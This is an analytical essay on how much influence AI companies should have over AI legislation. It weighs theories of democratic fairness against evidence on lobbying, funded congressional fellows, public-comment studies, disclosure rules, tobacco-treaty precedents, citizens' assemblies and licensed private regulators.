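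The accord has some of the same advantages. Outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor or whether its board committee has met, but not whether its controls work. Illinois has already made audits compulsory, and the FRONTIER Act would do so nationally. The obstacle is the president, who could veto a bill and said on the day of the signing that he would not support "guardrails". An order from a later president would be easier to obtain than a statute, but the reporting duty imposed by executive order after the 2023 commitments lasted only 15 months.

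A bill that contained only the accord's four layers would require little of the six signatories beyond what they have already promised. If they lobbied against it, they could not easily claim to have meant what they wrote about codifying those steps.

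## How much say should AI companies have in a democracy?

Mark Zuckerberg drafted most of the September accord on AI safety in about a week, and the public had no chance to comment. Someone could object to this procedure while approving of every line in the accord, or could accept that a president may take advice from anyone and object only that the accord is weak.

Philosophers disagree about how much good results and fair procedures each matter. Richard Arneson argues that only good results can justify giving some people power over others. On that view, a law that protects the public is no worse because a company wrote it. Others think a procedure can be unfair whatever it produces, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* explains. David Estlund combines the two ideas, arguing that democratic decisions have authority because democracy tends to make better decisions than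 a coin toss would and because all reasonable citizens can accept it as a way to decide.

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as requiring a bad outcome. Their definition therefore doesn't cover a company that gets a good law passed through an unfair process, and any objection to what the company did has to come from a theory of fair procedure.

### What companies know

The best argument for giving companies a large say is that they know things officials don't. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise. A developer knows how long its staff would need to detect a theft of model weights, and which safety tests give inconsistent results when repeated.

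This is a good reason to ask companies for evidence, but not to let them choose the law's aims. A surgeon knows the odds that an operation will succeed, but the patient decides whether a longer life is worth the pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar division of labour, proposed by the philosopher Thomas Christiano, in which citizens choose society's aims and experts work out how to achieve them. People learn a lot about their own values and interests from ordinary life, but very little about drafting legislation. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) adds that relying on experts in politics is not unusual, because people already rely on doctors and mechanics whose reasoning they cannot follow.

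Expertise does not produce agreement about aims anyway. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed on preventing harm, but on little else.

Aims and means are hard to separate in practice. Suppose regulators can choose between two safety tests. The strict one catches 9 out of 10 dangerous models but delays 30 out of 100 safe ones. The lenient one catches 7 of the 10 and delays 5 of the 100. Engineers can measure these rates, but they can't settle whether catching two more dangerous models is worth delaying 25 more safe ones. A company that recommends only one test has made that choice for the legislature, perhaps without noticing. Reporting the rates for both tests would be more useful.

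Christiano's division of labour also needs experts who faithfully pursue the aims citizens chose. A company's engineers may be honest, but their employer has its own aims. Estlund raises a further problem for rule by experts, which is that tests of expertise tend to select people with similar backgrounds and biases. For example, roughly three-quarters of the AI experts in Pew's survey were men.

### Who bears the cost

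A second argument is that companies should have a large say because a badly written law will harm them. This argument seems to have support in the democratic principle that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains the principle's appeal by saying that people with no say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control. A start-up that a licensing rule would close has this kind of claim to a say in the rule.

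AI companies have a stake in AI regulation, but so does everyone whom an AI model might harm. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses giving people more voting weight the more a decision affects them. The hypothetical safety rule from earlier would cost five firms $200 million each and bring 300 million people $10 each. If votes were proportional to the money at stake, each firm would have 20 million times the weight of one citizen. But the five firms together would have only a quarter of the votes, because they have $1 billion at stake and the public has $3 billion.

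Angell and Huseby also consider a proposal by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, in which everyone gets the same total voting power and may divide it among decisions as they like. An AI executive could use nearly all of it on AI law, but would then have little left for taxes or immigration. Lobbying has no such limit, since a company with enough money can lobby on everything at once.

The main difficulty with the principle is that who counts as affected depends on a decision nobody has made yet. If a legislature allows a dangerous model, the decision affects the people it harms, while a ban affects the people who would have used it. Goodin concluded that the only consistent answer is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for a law on frontier models could mean most of the world. A teacher in Kenya cannot vote in California but may use a model that California regulates.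 Warren notes that the principle often conflicts with the standard view of who belongs in a democracy.

The all-affected principle is therefore a poor way to allocate votes, but it is more useful to a committee checking who is missing from its witness list.

### The right to petition

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and courts apply it to companies as well as individuals. In *Noerr* (1961), trucking companies sued railroads over a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not forbid the campaign, even if the railroads wanted only to destroy their competitors. In the European Union, companies based in a member state may petition the European Parliament.

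In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require policymakers to listen or respond to people who petition them. Tenants' associations and unions have the same right to petition as OpenAI, so that right cannot justify giving OpenAI a better hearing. It is a strong argument against banning lobbying, but a weak one against requiring companies to disclose what they ask for.

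In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that freedom of speech gives companies the right to spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as they do so independently of candidates.

### Political equality

The usual argument for giving AI companies a smaller say is based on equality. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that citizens in a democracy should have adequate and equal opportunities to put questions on the agenda and to give reasons for their views. Few citizens will ever have Zuckerberg's opportunity to suggest an AI accord to the speaker of the House over dinner. Campaign Legal Center similarly observes that almost no Americans could ever spend as much on politics as large companies and their executives do.

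Christiano's version of the argument, which he calls public equality, requires that people can see that they are being treated as equals. Secret influence does not meet this requirement, even when it does no harm, because outsiders cannot check whether they are being treated as equals.

Perfect equality of influence is impossible. Ronald Dworkin argued that democratic debate always gives more influence to people who argue well and take part often, and few would want to silence them. A more realistic aim is to reduce the influence of wealth and private access.

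That would still leave a large gap. Christiano, following the economist Anthony Downs, thinks the main obstacle to political equality is the division of labour. Lawyers and executives learn about law and politics as part of their paid work, but a warehouse worker has to learn in the evening. Politicians also tend to respond more to affluent and educated people, a pattern that Gilens and Page's study, discussed earlier, tried to measure. OpenAI's staff would understand AI bills better than most voters even if nobody at the company made political donations. Christiano would give workers more say in running companies, through unions for example, partly to make them better informed about politics.

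### Why governments may defer without being asked

Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) gives a reason for business influence that does not depend on lobbying. Voters punish governments for unemployment and slow growth. In a market economy, private companies decide how much to invest and how many people to hire, and officials cannot order them to do more. Officials therefore try to offer conditions that companies like. They may do so without any threat or donation, because they can foresee the consequences. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the idea to the German state of Brandenburg, where a social democratic government dealt with Elon Musk over a Tesla factory.

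American AI policy has similar features. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration resists AI regulation partly because it fears that slower development could bring down a stock market that AI shares have lifted. Gavin Newsom opened his argument for vetoing SB 1047 with the number of leading AI companies in California. A register of lobbyists would not address either concern.

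This advantage does not let companies block every law they oppose. Paster asks why capitalist countries adopted social benefits and workers' participation rights, which raised labour costs and restricted employers, if business was so powerful. The advantage should also be smaller where companies cannot escape a law by moving. A developer that leaves San Francisco for Texas takes its jobs and taxes with it, but it must still obey California's AI law if it wants Californian customers.

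### Do rival interests check one another?

Pluralists think critics of business influence underestimate competition between organised groups. Dahl's early work describes democracy as rule by shifting coalitions of minorities, each knowing and caring about a few subjects. There is evidence that business often loses. An article in American Affairs describes Mark A. Smith's study of well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

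AI companies have lost to rival interests too. Publishers and record companies helped keep copyright duties in the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic supported state laws that Meta's trade associations opposed.

Lindblom answered that businesses quarrel in public over secondary issues but agree on "grand issues", such as the autonomy of private companies, and that these seldom reach the political agenda. Dahl came to accept part of this criticism. In 1976 he and Lindblom wrote that it had been a mistake to treat business as one interest group among others.

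For AI companies, audits and incident reports look like secondary issues, while continuing to build more capable models looks like a grand issue, since most of the companies' value depends on it. The 2023 Senate hearings fit this description, because witnesses and senators hardly discussed slowing down. The events of September 2026 fit it less well, because Amodei's call for a slower pace started a public argument among industry leaders. Trump then quickly rejected an international slowdown, according to Forlini.

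Even at a slower pace, AI development would continue, and the companies that asked for the slowdown presumably expect to be among the developers. Their rivalry is a useful check only where they disagree, so opposition to positions they share has to come from outside the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one attempt, a declaration on AI policy whose supporters included labour unions, a conservative think tank, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. These supporters do not all share the AI safety movement's worst fears, so their alliance may not survive the drafting of a bill.

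### A good clause from a private meeting

Suppose a bill requires developers to announce any theft of model weights within three days. A company's lobbyist meets a committee aide in private and explains that an early announcement could show other thieves how to get in. The lobbyist proposes a clause requiring developers to tell the state within three days and the public once they have fixed the weakness, or after 30 days at the latest. The aide agrees, and the clause becomes law. Nobody paid the aide or any legislator, and independent security experts later conclude that the clause made people safer.

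| Theory | What is wrong | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Nothing, because the public gained | Nothing needed |
| Results alone | Nothing about this clause, though the practice may be harmful | Evidence that private meetings improve laws overall |
| Political equality | Others had no equal chance to propose or object | Publishing the proposal and inviting replies before the vote |
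| All-affected principle | People whom a theft might harm had no say | Consulting them |
| Lindblom | Nothing if the evidence persuaded the aide; a lot if the aide feared losing investment | Advice from someone with no investment to withdraw |
| Pluralism | Nothing if rival groups had similar access | Equal access for opponents |

Someone who cares only about results could still object to the practice. If eight out of ten such clauses are each worth $10 million to the public and the other two each cost it $100 million, the public loses $120 million overall. A legislator who remembers the eight good ones might never notice the loss.

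The clause also did more than correct a technical mistake, because the 30 days the lobbyist suggested strikes a balance between security and the public's interest in knowing about a theft. Publishing the proposal would have let others argue for 10 days or 60, and would have done little harm if the clause was as good as it seemed. The strongest case is therefore for giving companies a full and public hearing on how a law would work, but no special say over what it should achieve.

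### Copyright owners, unions and campaigners

Copyright owners are in much the same position as AI companies. They know what licences cost, they lose money under a bad rule, and they hope to profit from a good one. A record company that proposes a clause in private is open to the same objections as OpenAI would be.

Unions have a better claim than AI companies to speak for many people, because their members can usually vote their leaders out. Unions also pass on political information to workers who would otherwise get little of it. But they represent their members rather than everyone, and the Minnesota elevator operators planned to shut out unlicensed rivals, which is the kind of conduct that critics fear from AI companies.

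Civil society groups usually have no product to protect, although many depend on a few donors and have no members who could remove their leaders. They also tend to have less money. In September 2023, Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and others held a briefing in Congress on how existing AI harms civil rights. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that this loose alliance was far outgunned by a network funded by one foundation.

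### Congressional staff paid by a foundation

That foundation was Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear that AI could destroy humanity. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

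Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Raji feared that the network's focus on human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021.

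Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular offices. He added that Congress needed technical staff partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower it. Open Philanthropy said that its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and that it had played no active role in selecting or placing fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Senate offices said that senators made their own decisions.

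A 2022 Open Philanthropy document weakens one of these replies. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Politico's article does not show that any fellow changed a bill. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan.

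Two months later, Bordelon's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023) reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay AI staff in Congress through a science nonprofit. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* reports that five AI companies supported the programme and that six fellows worked in Senate offices. These companies had a much more direct stake in AI law than Moskovitz did.

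The Horizon fellowships continued, and by November 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Another Moskovitz foundation had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. One fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, who later proposed giving American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips, but his office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the proposal. Some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation and against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments, which supports Horizon's claim that it doesn't require fellows to share one view.

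In September 2026 the dispute widened into a political campaign when senior Trump officials began attacking effective altruism by name (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". In a conservative student paper, Wang (2026, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*) alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. But advocacy groups normally coordinate their campaigns, as do trade associations, and this is a concern mainly when they hide it.

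### Donors without a commercial stake

A donor with nothing to sell has no financial reason to mislead legislators, so one objection to corporate influence does not apply. Political equality is still a reason to object, because most citizens could not pay for a dozen congressional aides, and a billionaire's sincerity does not justify giving them more say over the country's priorities.

Donors and companies are also hard to separate. Under his promise, Moskovitz would not get richer from Anthropic's success, but his foundations would have more to spend, possibly on AI policy. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, charges more broadly that Anthropic's allies are behind organisations that warn of AI's dangers. Even if their donors are close to Anthropic, these organisations may simply share its beliefs. Their advice would be more suspect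 if it changed whenever Anthropic's commercial interests did.

Another problem arises when one donor funds many of the people who advise a legislator. Suppose three advisers are each right 70 percent of the time. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 78 percent of the time. If they all repeat the same view, it will be right only 70 percent of the time, but their agreement may still make the legislator more confident. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists, which would make this overconfidence more likely. The same can happen when a company funds both a trade association and a think tank.

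Disclosure helps with this problem because people can discount advice when they know it comes from a common source. When NBC published work by a journalism fellow paid by the Tarbell Center, it told readers that an AI safety group partly funded the center, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The center says donors have no control over what its fellows write.

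Disclosure does not make influence equal, however, and Congress would still need the fellows' expertise. Without them, many offices would rely more on company lobbyists. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* argues that Congress should build its own expertise, which would make it less dependent on both fellows and lobbyists.

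## Which safeguards limit industry influence?

Each safeguard limits only some channels of influence. Hiring more expert staff, for example, would not protect Congress from super PACs. Each safeguard also has a drawback, usually lost time or expertise.

| Channel | Safeguards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Control of information | Government engineers, independent research money, public comment | High salaries, slower rules |
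| Private access | Lobbying registers, published meetings, legislative footprints | Paperwork, less candid advice |
| Conflicts of interest | Cooling-off periods, divestment, limits on contact | Fewer experts in government |
| Election money | Donor disclosure, coordination rules | Donors' privacy |
| Absence of the public | Citizens' assemblies | Months of work for an uncertain effect |
| Rules that companies write for themselves | Licensed private regulators | New bodies for companies to capture |

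### Engineers on the public payroll

A government with its own engineers can check what companies tell it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency, and the UK AI Security Institute both test frontier models. If a developer complains that a proposed safety test is unreliable, government staff can run the test themselves to check.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark point out that neither government had required companies to use the tests these bodies develop (Hadfield and Clark, 2026, *Regulatory Markets*). The American centre's budget is about $15 million a year, less than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. It also recruits from the industry it examines. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024, had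 worked at OpenAI. Recruits like Christiano know where to look for problems, and banning such hires would leave few qualified candidates.

There is little direct evidence that either institute has changed a law. The case for them rests more on what can happen when a regulator lacks the capacity to check companies' work. Hadfield and Clark give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019. American regulators had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems, although government inspectors had repeatedly reported that this oversight was inadequate.

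Governments can also seek advice from outside the industry. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) urges policymakers to ask experts, including mathematicians, about AI's abilities instead of relying on press releases. It also calls for publicly funded computer clusters, which would make academics less dependent on companies for computing power.

### Money for independent research

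Outside experts are a weaker check on companies when those companies choose which of them to fund. Pharmaceutical companies once funded and promoted heart researchers whose methods tended to show that certain drugs were safe, and many of these researchers became prominent as a result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how funding can distort a field even when every scientist in it is honest.

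Journals usually try to limit industry influence by asking authors to disclose their funding, but many authors don't. Meta's research site names more than a thousand people who received grants or fellowships, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's money. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts people and the second counts papers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports a clearer case, an article on AI policy in which five of the 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had not disclosed their ties to companies that new laws might affect.

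Disclosure also leaves the conflict of interest in place. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, suggest taxing an industry to pay for a research fund run by an independent body. Scientists would then not have to worry about losing their next grant over an unwelcome result.

Money alone would not give academics access to data. Those who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for the data, and had produced several papers before anyone discovered that many users were missing from it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose completely separating universities from industry, partly because some data is available only through collaboration. For AI, a research fund would work much better if researchers also had a legal right to examine models.

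### Who brings evidence to regulators

American agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and must consider them before issuing the final rule. Critics can use the comment period to answer a company's claims, but a company could also use it to overwhelm officials with technical material.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a University of Washington study from November 2026, looked for signs of this. The researchers collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI, held by ten agencies, that had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. After they removed comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and unreadable files, 2,664 remained. A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited, and the researchers checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

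Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but they cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation.

| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 |
| Civil society group | 2.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 |
| Trade association | 1.7 |
| Business | 1.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 |

Businesses mainly cited websites. Compared with businesses, universities cited research papers about eight times as often, and trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often. The researchers suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the associations making the legal arguments.

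The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other organisations did, as food companies had in an earlier study of health policy. But businesses were no more likely to do so. Thirty-eight organisations, 5 percent of the total, made 55 percent of these self-citations. They included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it consisted of preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations. Preprints were also common among commenters overall, making up 42 percent of the research papers cited.

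The study concludes that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. Its findings are good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with research, but citations are an imperfect measure of information. For example, a developer that describes an unpublished security failure cites nothing but may tell officials more than anyone else does. The researchers could not measure whether the evidence in the comments affected regulators. They also learned little about ordinary people, because they excluded 10,452 comments as too short, and ordinary people wrote roughly 80 percent of those.

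According to *Honest Brokers*, Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that when agencies cited a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Several studies by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters. Public comment therefore exposes a company's arguments to criticism but does not give its critics equal influence. It also takes months, which is a serious drawback when models improve as quickly as they do now.

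### Registers and legislative footprints

A lobbying register shows who is lobbying and roughly what they spend. The European Union's register hasn't discouraged the technology industry from lobbying, but it has made the growth in spending public. The industry's reported spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Published lists of meetings add names and dates, but usually omit what the lobbyists asked for.

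A legislative footprint is a record of who proposed which text and what officials did with it. At present, outsiders have to reconstruct this record themselves, as Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl did for the Digital Omnibus. They often depend on freedom-of-information requests, which fail if officials kept no notes of a meeting or consider its contents commercially sensitive.

California's committee analyses already come close to a legislative footprint, a public record of who influenced a bill. Readers can use them to trace the narrower definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53 to a letter from trade associations. But this openness did not stop legislators from granting the associations' request. A footprint is most useful if officials publish it before the vote, while opponents can still reply.

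Recording every proposal would have modest drawbacks. It would slow down a trilogue, and some companies would be less frank about their weaknesses. Officials could keep sensitive security details in a confidential annex. The record would also have to include spoken requests, because lobbyists would otherwise stop putting theirs in writing.

### Cooling-off periods and divestment

A cooling-off period bars former officials from lobbying their old colleagues for a set time. Former US senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members must wait one. These bans are easy to avoid, because a former senator can advise a company's lobbyists without contacting anyone in Congress. Cédric O's lobbying ban in France did not stop him from helping to launch a public letter against the European Parliament's AI rules.

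Banning former officials from working for any AI company would leave the government with less expertise, because many engineers would refuse government jobs that threatened their later careers. A ban on lobbying would hardly affect them, since few engineers want to become lobbyists. Restricting what former officials may do for a company makes more sense than stopping them from joining one.

Divestment rules require officials to sell investments that their decisions could affect. This removes an obvious motive for bias, but the rules' effect depends on who can grant exceptions. The White House, for example, waived its conflict-of-interest rules for David Sacks. Publishing the reasons for a waiver before it takes effect would help. Having to divest would also lead some investors and founders to turn down government posts, especially if their shares were hard to sell.

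### The tobacco treaty

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention goes much further, requiring member countries to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. Under its guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, be open about those meetings, and reject partnerships and non-binding agreements with the industry.

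Countries adopted this rule after decades of working with the industry. Gilmore and colleagues describe a 1972 voluntary agreement in Britain under which cigarette packs carried "health hints" such as "leave a long stub". Health warnings did not become compulsory there until 1991. A 1989 planning document written for a tobacco company showed that companies knew such agreements were ineffective. The companies promoted these agreements to prevent binding rules and to gain access to governments.

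Few countries follow the guidelines closely. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) examined 155 countries, of which 104 said they had taken measures under Article 5.3. Across all 155, governments had implemented only 16 percent of the recommendations studied. Most of that came from general rules on political finance and officials' conduct, unrelated to the treaty. New measures typically covered only the health ministry, so a tobacco company could still lobby the finance ministry. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the countries' reports were poor and the researchers' emails to 104 governments brought only 15 responses.

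Some evidence from tobacco policy suggests that keeping an industry at a distance helps. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* found that among 30 countries, those with more industry interference had weaker tobacco controls. *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dorotheo, 2015) found that in seven Southeast Asian countries, governments that had more unnecessary contact with the industry also faced more industry influence on policy. Both results are correlations, and a government determined to reduce smoking would probably keep the industry at a distance and adopt strong controls anyway.

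Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization*, held discussions with 258 officials and civil society representatives in 17 Indian states that had adopted policies to limit industry interference. Participants believed the policies had reduced visible interference and helped some agencies refuse industry money. But fewer than half of the states had an active committee to oversee the policy, and in nine states few officials outside the health department knew it existed. The apparent reduction could also mean companies had learned to hide their interference.

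### Does AI resemble tobacco?

Gilmore and colleagues argue that the lessons of tobacco apply to other industries. Because a cigarette has no interests, they write, the conflict must be between a company's duty to make profits and a government's duty to the public. The product determines only how much harm follows if nobody deals with that conflict. The AI Accountability Lab also draws on the campaign against tobacco when it calls for binding rules on contact between governments and AI companies.

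AI differs from tobacco in ways that weaken the comparison. Tobacco kills people who use it as intended, and governments want companies to sell less of it. Most governments want people to use AI, and a safer model may be worth more to its developer. Researchers also didn't need tobacco companies' help to discover that smoking causes cancer, but they do need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased AI model.

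If governments had applied Article 5.3 strictly to AI companies, they would have excluded Anthropic's support for state safety laws as well as Meta's opposition to them. California's legislators might not have learned that SB 1047 could accidentally prevent outsiders from testing models. Governments would also have had to reject the voluntary safety frameworks that three states later turned into law.

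Gilmore and colleagues would avoid some of these losses by keeping companies out while officials develop a policy, but allowing consultation, where necessary, on how to carry it out. A legislature could similarly decide without the industry how much risk from AI is acceptable, then ask developers in public whether a particular test works. The tobacco studies add that such a rule should cover every ministry, since restricting one sends lobbyists to another.

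### Election money

*Citizens United* rules out a cap on companies' independent election spending, but the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements in the same case. Campaign Legal Center therefore recommends stronger disclosure rules and better enforcement of the ban on coordination between super PACs and candidates.

Disclosure rules revealed Andreessen's and Horowitz's gifts to Leading the Future, but not who donated the money that Public First's nonprofit passed to a super PAC. Requiring groups to disclose the original donors of such transfers would fix this, but it would also expose people who support unpopular causes to harassment. Because of that risk, the Supreme Court stopped Alabama in 1958 from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights group.

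Neither remedy does much about threats. A super PAC doesn't need to coordinate with anyone to announce that it will attack the sponsor of a safety bill, and disclosure may make the threat more frightening by showing how rich the PAC's donors are. Campaign Legal Center ultimately wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. That would require the Supreme Court to reverse its position or a constitutional amendment, which normally needs two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A spending cap would also restrict groups that want stricter AI laws, including the ones that outspent Leading the Future on Alex Bores.

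### Forty people in Switzerland

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people, gives them time and expert advice, and asks them for recommendations. A company cannot choose the participants, though it may still influence the experts who brief them.

In 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, organised an assembly of 40 people selected at random to reflect the diversity of French-speaking Switzerland. The project also surveyed 734 residents, according to the centre's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. Assembly members drafted and approved 20 proposals. The centre says the proposals' aims include support for people whose jobs AI changes, labels for work made by humans, stronger copyright and action against cybercrime. It offers the proposals as a guide for policymakers, but there is no sign yet that they have changed a law.

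An earlier Belgian assembly had more political backing, but it met after negotiators had settled the AI Act's main terms. *Belgium's Citizen Panel on AI promises much* describes how it brought together 60 randomly selected people in early 2024, a few weeks before the European Parliament's final debate on the Act. Democracy Technologies reports that people could take part from age 16 and that a third of the members were young. The organisers asked members for a general vision of AI's future, not an opinion on the Act.

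A small assembly's vote is also an unreliable measure of public opinion. If 45 percent of a population supports a proposal, a majority of 40 randomly chosen people will support it about one time in five. The members' reasons are more useful than their exact vote. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests that assemblies should set out the public's values at the start and later judge whether institutions have respected them, leaving technical decisions and emergencies to others. An assembly could, for example, consider how many safe models a test may delay to catch one dangerous model. To affect the law, it would have to report before legislators write the first draft, and they would have to promise a written reply. This would add months to the process.

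### Private regulators

Hadfield and Clark think governments will never keep up with AI by themselves, but they don't want companies to write their own rules either. Under their proposal, a government would set the results it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete on cost and efficiency. The government would check the results and could suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

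Suppose the goal is to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. An expert group appointed by the government would license firms whose tests gave high confidence that a model did not help people make such weapons. Each developer would have to hire a licensed firm. These firms would have a stronger incentive than government laboratories to invent better and cheaper tests, because they would be competing for business.

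Ball based his plan for voluntary certification partly on theirs. Certified developers would have to pass yearly audits. People harmed by a customer's misuse could not sue a certified developer unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This limit on lawsuits is the proposal's largest drawback.

Clark co-founded Anthropic, which both proposed systems would regulate, and Politico reported that Ball was about to join OpenAI. Their interests are a reason to examine the proposals closely, but Hadfield and Clark published the first version of their proposal in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

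### Could companies capture them?

A private regulator that needs a company's business has a reason to be lenient, and there are few frontier developers. If three regulators divided six developers of similar size equally, each regulator would have two clients, and losing either one would cut its income by about half.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their system needs enough companies to support real competition. They also point to the credit rating agencies of 2008, which had no formal government oversight and little liability for their mistakes.

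Ball's main defence is that the government could revoke a lax regulator's licence, which would remove legal protection from all of its clients. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lenient. But with so few regulators, revoking one licence could expose a third of the industry to lawsuits, so officials might hesitate. Ball also suggests making regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many of them come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards. Strict limits would exclude some of the people who understand frontier models best.

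Stopping companies from choosing their own auditors might be more effective. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that the hope of repeat business threatens an auditor's independence. It cites an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Illinois could try something similar with its AI audits. But random assignment would weaken the competition that Hadfield, Clark and Ball expect to produce better methods.

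Companies could also lobby the officials who set the goals and grant the licences. Those officials would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad private regulator, so the government would still need engineers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. This body could inspect auditors, fine them and revoke their accreditation, and it could pay higher salaries than a government agency. The government would approve its standards. Companies would probably lobby this body too, but it would not depend on any one of them for contracts.
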